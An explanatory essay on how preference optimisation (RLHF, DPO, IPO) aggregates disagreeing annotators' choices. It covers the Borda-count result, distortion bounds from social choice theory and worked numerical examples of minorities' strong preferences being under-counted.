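# Does preference optimisation such as RLHF or DPO serve the people a model is deployed among?

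## What preference optimisation does and what the question asks

Preference optimisation is a stage in training a language model. A developer first trains the model on a large body of text, then shows people pairs of its responses, asks which of the two they prefer, and adjusts the model so that it produces more of what they chose. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has much the same aim but takes fewer steps. Developers collect choices because people find it easier to tell which of two answers is better than to write the better one, as Nathan Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF. He adds that developers use preferences where no right answer exists, such as in judging which of two poems is better or which of two tones is kinder.

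People also disagree on those matters, but RLHF and DPO treat all the choices as though one person had made them. The question is whether a model trained this way serves the many different people who use it, and the answer depends a good deal on the details of the training.

### One prompt from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a model, "My neighbour plays loud music at night. What should I do?" The model assigns a probability to each possible response, and a rule that does this is called a policy. The model before preference optimisation, which has usually had some further training on examples of good answers, is the reference policy, written π₀. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example allows only two responses: a blunt one (knock on the door and tell them to stop), with probability 0.2, and a careful one about noise diaries, landlords and local rules, with probability 0.8.

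The developer samples two responses from the model and asks an annotator to choose between them. The record contains the prompt, the winner w and the loser l. Some interfaces collect more detail, such as a grade on an eight-point scale, but according to Lambert almost everyone reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

Next comes the reward, a number r(x) for each response x. The usual bridge between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that x wins against y:

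P(x ≻ y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give even odds, a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The developer looks for the rewards under which the recorded choices would have been most probable (maximum likelihood), which means minimising the loss

L(r) = − Σ log σ(r(w) − r(l))

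with the sum running over all recorded comparisons. If 100 annotators compare the two answers about the neighbour and 70 choose the blunt one, the loss is smallest when the blunt answer's reward exceeds the careful one's by log(70/30), about 0.85. Only the difference matters; adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing. In a real system r is a neural network, often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, so it can also score responses that nobody has compared.

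The developer then trains the policy π to earn reward without moving too far from where it started:

maximise E[r(x)] − λ KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x))

The expectation E is over responses x drawn from π. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more probability on responses that π₀ rarely gives. The weight λ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it learnt from, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

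A response is a string of discrete words, so the developer cannot simply differentiate this objective and uses reinforcement learning instead. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), though *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) also lists variants such as GRPO. PPO samples responses from the current policy, scores each one by its reward minus λ log(π(x)/π₀(x)), and raises the probability of those that score higher than expected, in small steps.

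The objective has an exact solution, which is useful even though no developer can compute it for all possible text:

q(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/λ) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π₀(x) exp(r(x)/λ) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective equals λ log Z − λ KL(π ‖ q). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals q, so q is the solution.

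For the noisy neighbour, λ = 1 raises the probability of the blunt answer from 20% to 37%, and λ = 0.5 raises it to 58%. With λ = 0.1 it passes 99.9%, so the model almost always gives the blunt answer even though the annotators split 70–30. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn that when the penalty is weak, a small gap in reward can move a large amount of probability, and a mistake in combining people's judgements that looked minor in the rewards becomes a large one in the policy.

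Some theoretical work replaces the penalty with a limit, τ, on the KL divergence. The choice makes little difference, because Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that a policy that solves the penalty version also solves the limit version when τ is set to that policy's divergence.

### DPO as a rearrangement of the same problem

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution also works backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

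r(x) = λ log(q(x)/π₀(x)) + λ log Z

The awkward term is Z, a sum over every response the model could give. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and λ log Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. Put what remains into the reward-fitting loss, with the policy in training, π, in the place of q:

L(π) = − Σ log σ( λ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − λ log(π(l)/π₀(l)) )

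This is the DPO loss. The developer minimises it on the recorded choices, without using a separate reward model or sampling new responses during training. Each step makes the winner more probable and the loser less probable, and the step is larger when the current policy misorders the pair more badly.

The meaning of β varies between papers. Rafailov and colleagues use it for the KL weight (λ above), and Halpern and colleagues use it for the inverse, 1/λ. Gölz and colleagues use it for how reliably people's choices follow what they value. From here on, β has only that last meaning.

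RLHF and DPO are equivalent in the setting that Gölz and colleagues analyse, so all their results about RLHF also hold for DPO. That setting assumes that the policy can take any distribution over responses and that the data include comparisons between all of them. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that DPO drops a constraint that RLHF keeps, so it admits every RLHF solution and possibly others, and can go wrong where few comparisons cover the responses. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the two methods can settle on different policies. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which DPO can fail even with unlimited data. In it, a model that cannot represent every policy moves in the desired direction, in the opposite direction, or perhaps not at all, depending on how often each pair of responses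 was compared. The theory of DPO's effect on a population therefore describes an idealised version of DPO.

### One reward and no names

The reward-fitting loss contains a reward r, a winner w and a loser l, but no index for the annotator. The fit therefore does not depend on who made each choice or whether the same person made two of them. The same is true of DPO, because its loss is the reward-fitting loss rewritten.

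Fitting one reward to everyone's choices treats them as the choices of a single person. Suppose the 70–30 result came from 100 nearly indifferent people, each of whom would pick the blunt answer seven times in ten. A reward gap of 0.85 then describes every one of them. If the result came instead from 70 people who would always pick the blunt answer and 30 who would always pick the careful one, the data and the fitted gap would be the same, but the gap would describe none of them. Halpern and colleagues say the underlying assumption is that annotators are interchangeable and their conflicts are noise around a common truth. Gölz and colleagues describe a "mythical user" whose utility best explains everyone's choices at once. When people's preferences do differ, the fit amounts to a vote, and under ideal conditions it ranks responses by the Borda count, a known voting rule.

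A model with room for disagreement gives each person i a utility uᵢ(x), a number between 0 and 1 for how much that person gets from response x, and applies the Bradley–Terry formula one person at a time:

P(i prefers x to y) = σ(β(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)))

People choose almost at random when β is near zero, and when β is very large they pick the response they prefer almost every time, even if the preference is slight. Gölz and colleagues suppose that a user picks the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time, which makes β about 4.6. At that value, users pick the response they prefer only 61% of the time when the utility gap is 0.1.

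### What serving people would mean

Gölz and colleagues use average utility as their measure. The average utility of a response is the mean utility that users get from it. The average utility of a policy is the mean of that figure over the responses it gives, weighted by their probabilities. Economists call this utilitarian social welfare.

The answer chosen most often may not be the one with the highest average utility. Suppose the 70 people in the example get a utility of 0.6 from the blunt answer and 0.5 from the careful one, while the other 30, who have reason to fear the neighbour, get 0 and 0.9. The average utility is then 0.42 for the blunt answer and 0.62 for the careful one. If everybody reliably picks their favourite, the blunt answer wins 70 to 30, and RLHF with λ = 0.1 lowers the model's average utility from 0.58 to 0.42. Less reliable choices can reverse this result. At β = 4.6,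 the 70 pick the blunt answer only 61% of the time and the 30 hardly ever do, so it wins just 43% of comparisons and training raises average utility. The numbers are invented, so the example shows that such cases can arise but not how common they are. Distortion, the measure that Gölz and colleagues introduce, is the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility delivered, in the worst case over populations.

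Adding utilities across people assumes that a gain of 0.1 to one user is exactly as good as a gain of 0.1 to another. A classic argument for adding them is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 and that *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies to RLHF. Suppose that each person's preferences over gambles fit expected-utility theory, that society's preferences do so too and treat everyone alike, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Then society has to rank options by the sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not provide a common scale for measuring those utilities. Gölz and colleagues assume one by placing everybody's utilities between 0 and 1 and giving everybody the same β. The shared β is a strong assumption because choices in the model depend only on β multiplied by a gap in utility, so a careless annotator's choices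 can look the same as those of an annotator for whom little is at stake.

Lambert would object to an earlier assumption, that people's preferences fit a utility function at all. Expected-utility theory requires preferences to be complete, consistent and stable enough to fit one function, and he holds that RLHF meets essentially none of its conditions. People's preferences drift while they label, depend on how the interface frames the choice, are sometimes circular, and have many dimensions that are reduced to one number. If he is right, the problem affects both the method and the utility measure used to judge it. Negative results would still keep much of their force, because they show that the method can fail people even when their utilities are stable and comparable, which is an easier case than the real one. Reassuring results that rely on the same assumptions deserve more suspicion.

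Gölz and colleagues call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient" for a model that has to suit a varied population. An example adapted from Halpern and colleagues shows why it is not sufficient. One response is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but the first response scores higher on Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, which is a more egalitarian standard. Whether a high average is necessary is more debatable, because an egalitarian might accept a lower one if the worst off did better. But no step in RLHF or DPO trades average utility for gains to the worst off, so a high average is a fair minimum requirement for these methods.

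Whether training serves "the people a model is deployed among" is therefore more than one question. The narrowest is whether the trained policy gives the annotators close to the highest average utility they could have had. Most of the theory addresses this question, which also has the most precise answers.

A high average utility across annotators does not guarantee that every group of them does well. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a small example with two equally common types of user and two responses. Each type values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy that treats all users alike has an average utility of 1/2, whether it mixes the two responses evenly or always gives the first and leaves half the users with nothing. A policy given each user's type could reach an average of 1.

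Annotators may not resemble users, so a developer could combine the annotators' choices perfectly and still fail users who want something else. Gölz and colleagues assume the resemblance by modelling each annotator as a random draw from the user population. Halpern and colleagues note that in practice a small set of evaluators has to stand in for a much broader population. Lambert lists as open questions whether the labels people give at work carry over to end users, and whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

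The evidence suggests that RLHF and DPO can serve annotators tolerably well on average, but whether they do depends on conditions that neither method enforces. The most important is how closely the compared responses match those the reference policy tends to give. Gölz and colleagues prove that when the two differ greatly, the loss to annotators can grow exponentially with β. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues also centre their analysis on this mismatch, and judge RLHF with clipped rewards to be a "decent" aligner by the utilitarian standard. Neither RLHF nor DPO guarantees anything for a particular group, and neither can correct for differences between annotators and users.

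## How disagreeing people become one reward

A developer who fits one reward to many people's choices settles their disagreements, whether or not anyone intends it. Because the choices carry no names, the most they can reveal, however many the developer collects, is how often users prefer one response to another, averaged over all of them:

p(x ≻ y) = the average over users i of σ(β(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)))

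This is the win rate of x against y. A hundred responses have 4,950 such win rates, which the fit has to replace with a hundred rewards. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda score, which is a response's average win rate against the responses that annotators compare it with. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the corresponding voting rule in the eighteenth century.

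### From win rates to rewards

Suppose the developer draws both responses in every comparison independently from the same comparison distribution μ, so that x turns up with probability μ(x). Suppose also that there are plenty of comparisons and that each response can have any reward at all. The loss from reward fitting is then

L(r) = − Σ μ(x) μ(y) p(x ≻ y) log σ(r(x) − r(y))

with the sum running over all ordered pairs. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero. Only comparisons that involve x depend on r(x), and differentiating them gives

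μ(x) Σ μ(z) [σ(r(x) − r(z)) − p(x ≻ z)] = 0

where the sum now runs over the opponents z. Dividing by μ(x) and rearranging gives

B(x) = Σ μ(z) p(x ≻ z) = Σ μ(z) σ(r(x) − r(z))

The middle expression is the Borda score of x. The right-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted rewards predict for x. So the fit reproduces each response's average win rate, though it may get the win rates between particular pairs of responses wrong.

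The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(x) for every response x, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

Halpern and colleagues trace the identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Developers often add a small penalty on large rewards, because a response that never loses would otherwise get an infinite reward. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that, with this penalty, a response's observed average win rate equals its predicted one plus a small multiple of its reward. When every pair of responses is compared equally often, ranking them by reward still gives the Borda ranking.

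### Better on average, but ranked lower

But Borda scores need not follow average utility. Suppose β is still 4.6, and 30% of users value response x at 1 and response y at 0, while the other 70% value x at 0 and y at 0.2. The average utility of x is 0.30, more than twice y's average of 0.14.

The 30% choose x with probability σ(4.6) = 0.990. The 70% choose it with probability σ(−0.92) = 0.285. The win rate of x is therefore

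0.3 × 0.990 + 0.7 × 0.285 = 0.496

So x loses very slightly more often than it wins, and y gets the higher reward.

This happens because σ flattens out as the choice probability approaches 1. A member of the minority has five times as much at stake as a member of the majority, a gap of 1 against a gap of 0.2. But the minority member's preference moves the choice probability from 0.5 to 0.99, a shift of 0.49, which is only a little over twice the majority member's shift of 0.215.

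More careful annotators would make matters worse, as with the noisy neighbour. At β = 1, when people choose quite erratically, x wins 53% of the time and gets the higher reward. At β = 10 it wins 38%, and if everyone always picked their favourite it would win 30%. Because people make fewer errors when they care more, perfectly reliable choices would show which response each person prefers but not how strongly.

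The effect on the policy depends on how hard the developer optimises. The two rewards differ by only 0.014. If the reference policy gives the two responses equal probability, RLHF with a KL weight of λ = 0.1 raises the probability of y only to about 53.5%. With λ = 0.001, the model almost always gives y, and average utility falls from 0.22 to 0.14.

Siththaranjan and colleagues interpret a response's Borda score as its average percentile, assuming that people reliably choose what they prefer and that all responses are equally common. A response's percentile for one user is the share of responses that the user likes less, and the Borda score averages this share over users. Unlike average utility, it doesn't count how much better one response is than another. If a user finds most responses middling and a few very good or very bad, the percentile understates how good or bad those few are.

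Their example is an imaginary chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Fitting a reward to everyone's choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which spares the majority a small annoyance but does the poorer students much greater harm. The researchers also warn that counting strong preferences in full can let the people with the most extreme views decide the result, but by the standard of average utility, under-counting those preferences is still an error.

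They also prove that the Borda ranking and the average-utility ranking agree when people's departures from the average are independent between responses and follow the same distribution for each (plus a mild technical condition). The example with x and y breaks this condition because users differ much more about x than about y. The method is therefore safest where the pattern of disagreement doesn't depend on the response, and least safe where one response matters a lot to a few people.

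Siththaranjan and colleagues found some experimental support in a synthetic test with responses numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response numbered a was worth a to everybody; above 0.8, it was worth 2a to half the population and nothing to the rest. Average utility therefore rises steadily across the range, but the Borda score halves at 0.8. The fitted reward closely followed the Borda score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on the harmlessness data and 25.1% for the model trained on both.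 This shows a real reward model merging two standards into one compromise score. It is weaker evidence about people with different values, since the annotators were following different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose fitting a distribution of scores to each response to keep such disagreement visible.

### The ranking depends on what annotators compare

With two responses, changing μ can't change the order. With three it can, and a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues contains a good example. Divide their utilities by ten to put them on the 0-to-1 scale, and suppose that people always choose what they prefer:

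| Share of users | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average utility | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

Suppose response a has the highest average utility, and 60% of users prefer it to b and 60% prefer it to c, while 90% prefer b to c. If all three responses are equally common, and comparing a response with itself counts as half a win, the Borda scores are 0.57 for a, 0.60 for b and 0.33 for c. The fitted reward therefore ranks b first, contrary to both majority preference and average utility.

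For a general comparison distribution, B(a) − B(b) = 0.1 − 0.4μ(c), so a ranks above b only if c makes up less than a quarter of the responses the developer samples. Sampling more of c, the worst response, can therefore put b first without any change in people's preferences, because b beats c by a wider margin than a does. When the comparisons come from the model's own output, what the model tends to produce before training helps determine which response ranks first when annotators disagree.

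Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. An answer like response b benefits from this, because few people love it but most prefer it to something else. The classic complaint about Borda is that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

It also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60% who like a best pretend to prefer c to b, b's score falls to 0.40 and a comes first.

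All of this relies on drawing the two responses independently. Otherwise, each response is compared with a different mix of alternatives, and its share of wins no longer determines its rank. If annotators compare only a with b and b with c, equally often, b wins 65% of its comparisons and a wins 60%, but the fitted reward is higher for a because a wins most of its comparisons with b. If they compare only a with c and b with c, the fit puts b well ahead of a, although 60% of users prefer a to b. Gölz and colleagues derive the general condition for pairs that the developer doesn't draw independently.

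The fitted rewards also depend on how the labels are combined. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems collect several opinions on each pair and keep only the majority vote. The rewards then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the example above, this ranks response a first for any comparison distribution. But keeping only the majority vote treats a 51–49 split as unanimous, which discards even the little information win rates give about how much people care.

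### DPO and IPO give the same ranking

DPO handles people's disagreements the same way. Its loss is the reward-fitting loss with λ log(π(x)/π₀(x)) in place of the reward, and Gölz and colleagues show that this also holds for a mixed population. The implicit reward that minimises this loss therefore ranks responses by Borda score.

DPO's ranking applies to the ratio π(x)/π₀(x), the factor by which training multiplies each response's probability. The probabilities themselves can be in a different order. In the two-response example, if the reference policy gives x 90% of the time, DPO with λ = 0.1 lowers that to just under 89%, which is a small move in the wrong direction.

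Another one-step method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), drops the Bradley–Terry model and aims at win rates directly. In its ideal form, it looks for the policy whose responses win most often against responses drawn from μ, less the usual KL penalty:

maximise Σ π(x) Σ μ(z) p(x ≻ z) − λ KL(π ‖ π₀)

The inner sum is B(x), so IPO maximises the expected Borda score. Without the penalty, it puts all its probability on the response with the highest score, as RLHF and DPO also do. With the penalty, the solution is proportional to π₀(x) exp(B(x)/λ), so the ratio π(x)/π₀(x) again follows the Borda ranking.

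Fitted reward and Borda score space a, b and c differently. When the three are equally common, b leads a by about 0.15 in fitted reward but by only 0.03 in Borda score. At λ = 0.1, RLHF and DPO multiply the odds of b against a by about 4.3, while IPO multiplies them by 1.4. IPO changes the odds less at the same λ, but it doesn't under-count strong preferences any less, because it uses the same win rates.

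This equivalence assumes the same idealised policy and data as the one between RLHF and DPO, and also that the comparisons come in the same proportions for every method. The Borda result is best read as describing what these methods optimise for under ideal conditions.

### Near-copies of a response

The same answer can be worded in many ways, and because Borda depends on μ, adding a paraphrase can change which answer wins. Suppose the last row of the table above were different, and the 10% who like c best ranked a above b. Response a would then beat b with 70% of users, and its Borda score would be 0.60 to b's 0.57 if the three responses were equally common. If we then added an equally common paraphrase of c, the least popular response, and everyone valued it exactly as they value c, a would stay at 0.60 but b would rise to 0.65 and win.

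Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy of one response changes the fitted rewards only slightly, and they prove that standard reward fitting lacks this property. The problem is likely to arise with language models because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, a model's samples tend to cluster around a few answers and vary in phrasing or length, which annotators hardly care about. How many variants of each answer end up in the data depends on sampling and filtering, which have little to do with what people want.

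As a remedy, Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Near-copies split their region of the space, so they also split its weight. If c and its paraphrase split the weight that c had alone, a returns to first place. In a case study that used answers to a single prompt and language models as annotators, adding near-copies changed the standard fit significantly more than the weighted one.

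The weights depend on how someone chooses to measure the distance between responses. Two answers that differ by one word may be interchangeable, or they may contradict each other if that word is "not". Weighting also doesn't fix the under-counting of strong preferences, which occurs in the example with x and y even though it contains no copies.

### When the reward has to be computed from features

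So far each response has had its own reward, but a real reward model computes rewards from features of the text. This can break guarantees that the Borda ranking would otherwise provide.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest version, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features and each person's preferences come from their own weighting of those features. They test it against two requirements. Pareto optimality requires that a response everyone prefers to another get the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some choice of weights can produce that ranking, the fitted reward must produce it.

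The Borda ranking meets the first requirement but not the second, as the example with a, b and c showed. Linear rewards can fail both, and Ge and colleagues prove that such failures exist for a broad family of convex losses, including the one RLHF uses.

For example, suppose that the reward model's only inputs are a response's detail and accuracy, each scored out of 100. Everyone likes accuracy, but people disagree about detail. The 70% who like it judge a response by accuracy plus detail, and the 30% who dislike it judge by accuracy minus detail. They compare four responses, each pair equally often, and always choose the one they prefer.

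| Response | Detail | Accuracy | Value to the 70% | Value to the 30% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very long | 100 | 50 | 150 | −50 | 1.04 |
| Long | 75 | 50 | 125 | −25 | 0.68 |
| Short, slightly better | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.008 |
| Short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers the slightly better of the two short answers, but the fitted reward ranks it lower. The fit gives each point of detail a weight of about +0.014 and each point of accuracy about −0.008, so it penalises accuracy, the one quality everybody wants. It also fails majority consistency, because it doesn't reproduce the majority's ranking even though that ranking was available.

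This happens because every comparison except the one between the two short answers splits 70–30. To match those splits, the reward gap between "very long" and "long" should be similar to the gap between "long" and "short". If the reward depended on detail alone, the second gap would be three times the first. A negative weight on accuracy narrows the second gap, since both long answers have 50 points of accuracy and the short ones have almost none. The unanimous comparison between the short answers favours a positive weight, but it has little effect on the fit because they differ by only one point.

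It is unclear how much this should worry a developer, because the theorem shows that such cases exist but not how often they occur. The unanimous improvement lost in my example is also tiny. Large reward models learn their own features and are far more flexible than a weighted sum of two scores, although Halpern and colleagues report that the failure extends to richer classes of reward.

Respecting unanimous preferences is also the more important of the two requirements. A reward that ranks a response higher than one everyone prefers can lower everybody's utility. Failing to follow the majority may be harmless or even good. In the two-response example, the majority prefers y, which is worse on average.

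Other methods can meet both requirements. Ge and colleagues construct one such rule, but they also prove that replacing the labels with majority votes is not enough, since any linear rule that uses only majority preferences must violate Pareto optimality in some case. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy show that reweighting the usual loss can also work. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) replaces the loss with linear programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints, and proves that any solution of the simpler program gives a reward that meets both requirements.

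### Richer features expose more disagreement

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a better description of each response solves one problem but exposes another. In their example, users prefer the first of three responses to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each time by two to one. Such a cycle can arise even when each user's own preferences are consistent.

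If the reward model's features can't distinguish the first response from the third, the model has to give both the same reward, so it predicts an even split between them where the data show two to one. Even with features that distinguish all three responses, the model can't fit the data, because the differences in reward around the cycle must add up to zero, and each would have to be log 2 to match the win rates.

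Dong and colleagues measure how far the loss exceeds the lowest value that any predictor of the pooled choices could reach. They split this excess exactly into embedding loss, which comes from responses that the features fail to distinguish, and agreement cost, which comes from win rates that no single reward can reproduce. A similar result holds for DPO.

They tested this on synthetic data and three real datasets: joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot conversations. As the number of feature dimensions grew, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

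The last finding needs some care because, if a richer set of features keeps every distinction the poorer one made, a reward model can ignore the new distinctions and do exactly as well as before. The best possible fit can't get worse, so any rise in the total excess must come from restrictions on the reward or from imperfect fitting. In the three-response cycle, the total excess is about 0.057 per comparison of two different responses with either set of features. It is all embedding loss with the coarse features and all agreement cost with the fine ones. The better-supported conclusion is that cycles impose a minimum error on any single reward, which better features can't remove.

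A reward can also fit the pooled choices and still serve users poorly. With only two responses, x and y, there is no cycle, so one reward reproduces the win rate exactly and both parts of the excess loss are zero. But that reward still gives the higher score to the response that is worth less than half as much to the average user.

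## How the loss is measured, and the part no method can avoid

A model that always gives y delivers an average utility of 0.14 to users who could have had 0.30 from x. Dividing the second number by the first gives 2.14, the distortion of that outcome for that population. To score a whole training method, Gölz and colleagues take the worst case:

distortion of a method = the maximum, over all populations, of (best achievable average utility) / (average utility of the policy the method returns)

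A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that some population gets only half of what it could have had. The definition allows the method unlimited comparisons, which rules out sampling error. The loss therefore comes only from how the method combines people's choices and from what those choices fail to reveal.

If training has a KL limit, the numerator is the best average that any policy within the limit could reach, and the worst case also covers every reference policy and every limit. The developer has to fix the limit in advance. If the limit were instead set to the trained policy's own divergence, a method that returned the reference policy unchanged would have a divergence of zero, be compared only with itself, and get a perfect score.

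Without a KL limit, the policy can put all its probability on one response, so the numerator is the highest average utility of any response. This is the simplest setting and the closest to an election.

### Ballots without intensity

*The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2006) introduced the measure for elections in which voters have a utility for each option but submit only a ranking. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two options, a and b, and voters who split evenly between them. The rankings give no reason to pick one over the other. Suppose a wins, but its supporters value both options at about 1/2, while b's supporters value b at 1 and a at 0. The average utility is then about 1/4 for a and 3/4 for b, so b would have been about three times better.

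Work on larger elections usually assumes that each voter's utilities add up to 1. Even with this assumption, plurality, which elects the option with the most first places, has distortion of order m² for m options. At least 1/m of the voters rank the winner first, and each of them must value it at 1/m or more, so its average utility is at least 1/m², while no option can average more than 1. No rule that always selects a single winner can do better than order m².

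Borda does even worse. Suppose half the voters rank four options a, b, d, c and the other half rank them c, b, d, a. Option b is everyone's second choice and has the highest Borda score. If all voters value their favourite at 1 and everything else at 0, b is worth 0 to everyone, so the ratio is infinite.

Randomising lowers distortion. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, judged voting rules by the utilities behind the ballots and designed rules that give each option a probability. One of these rules picks an option uniformly at random half the time and otherwise picks in proportion to a score that awards 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place, 1/3 for each third place and so on. According to Anshelevich and colleagues, its distortion is of order √m log m, where m is the number of options, and no randomised rule can do better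 than order √m.

A case with 100 options shows where the √m comes from. The voters form ten equal groups, each with its own favourite. Any rule must give at least one of the ten favourites, which we can call a, a probability of 1/10 or less. Suppose a's supporters value it at 1 and everything else at 0, while all the other voters value every option at 0.01. Option a then averages 0.109 and each of the others 0.009. The rule's average is at most 0.019, so its distortion is at least 5.7. With 10,000 options and 100 groups, the same construction raises this lower bound to about 51.

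A language model can produce far more responses than anyone could list, so a guarantee that weakens as √m grows, where m is the number of possible responses, is useless to its developer.

### What noisy choices add

A ranking shows that a voter prefers a to b but not by how much. Choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model contain some of the missing information, because people make fewer errors when they have more at stake. A single choice reveals little about the user who made it, but how often users choose a over b, pooled across many choices, depends on how strongly they feel.

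The idea is easiest to see in a model by Caragiannis and Procaccia. Each voter's utilities add up to 1, and each voter chooses one option with a probability equal to their utility for it. A voter who values a at 0.7 and b at 0.3 votes for a 70% of the time. With enough voters, each option's share of the vote equals its average utility, so the option with the most votes is the best one and distortion is 1, however many options there are.

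Pairwise choices would work equally well if the probability of picking x over y rose linearly with the gap in utility, because averaging that probability over users would then give the average gap. But the logistic function σ is curved, and Halpern and colleagues point out that with any curved function, two populations can have identical win rates but different average utilities, even when there are only two responses. The problem's size depends on how much σ curves over the range of gaps users can have. For gaps between −1 and 1, σ is almost straight at β = 1 but close to a step at β = 10.

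Distortion is calculated as if data were unlimited, so it leaves out the extra comparisons needed when reliability is low. Suppose every user prefers x to y by 0.1. At β = 4.6, x wins 61.3% of comparisons, and about 80 comparisons put that rate two standard errors from an even split. At β = 0.1, x wins 50.25%, and the same confidence takes about 160,000 comparisons.

### Two straight lines around the curve

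Gölz and colleagues turn this into a guarantee by trapping σ between straight lines. Write d for a user's gap u(x) − u(y), which lies between −1 and 1, and define two slopes:

S = β/4, the slope of σ(βd) at d = 0, where it is steepest

s = σ(β) − 1/2, the slope of the straight line that joins the curve's points at d = 0 and d = 1

At β = 4.6, S is 1.15 and s is 0.49. For positive gaps the curve bends downwards, so it lies below its tangent at zero and above the line that joins its two ends:

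s·d ≤ σ(βd) − 1/2 ≤ S·d, for d between 0 and 1

For negative gaps the curve is the mirror image and the inequalities reverse:

S·d ≤ σ(βd) − 1/2 ≤ s·d, for d between −1 and 0

The two upper bounds combine into one that holds for every user:

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))) − 1/2 ≤ S·u(x) − s·u(y)

Utilities are never negative. If the user prefers x, the left side is at most S·u(x) − S·u(y), and replacing the second S with the smaller s cannot lower this bound. If the user prefers y, the left side is at most s·u(x) − s·u(y), and replacing the first s with the larger S cannot lower this bound either.

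The right side is now linear in the user's two utilities, so averaging over users simply turns utilities into average utilities. Writing A(x) for the average utility of x gives

p(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ S·A(x) − s·A(y)

and exchanging x and y gives

p(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≥ s·A(x) − S·A(y)

This pair of inequalities is the linearisation lemma. Now suppose that y wins at least half of its comparisons with x. The left side of the second inequality is then zero or less, so s·A(x) ≤ S·A(y), and therefore

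A(x) / A(y) ≤ S/s = (β/4) / (σ(β) − 1/2) = (β/2)(1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

The last step uses the identity σ(β) − 1/2 = (1 − e^−β) / (2(1 + e^−β)). A response that wins or ties against x can be worse than x by at most this factor. The example with x and y, at 2.14, is close to the limit for its β.

| β | How often a user picks the best possible response over the worst | Factor S/s | Share of the best average that this guarantees | Win rate above which the winner must have the higher average |
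|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% | 50.5% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 76% | 52.7% |
| log 99, about 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 43% | 62% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% | 74% |

The last column shows the highest win rate a response can have when the two average utilities are equal. At β = 4.6, this maximum is 62%, reached when 27% of users prefer y by 1 and 73% prefer x by 0.37. If x wins more often than that, it must have the higher average utility. Win rates can therefore mislead only in fairly close contests, though at β = 10 these include splits as uneven as 74–26.

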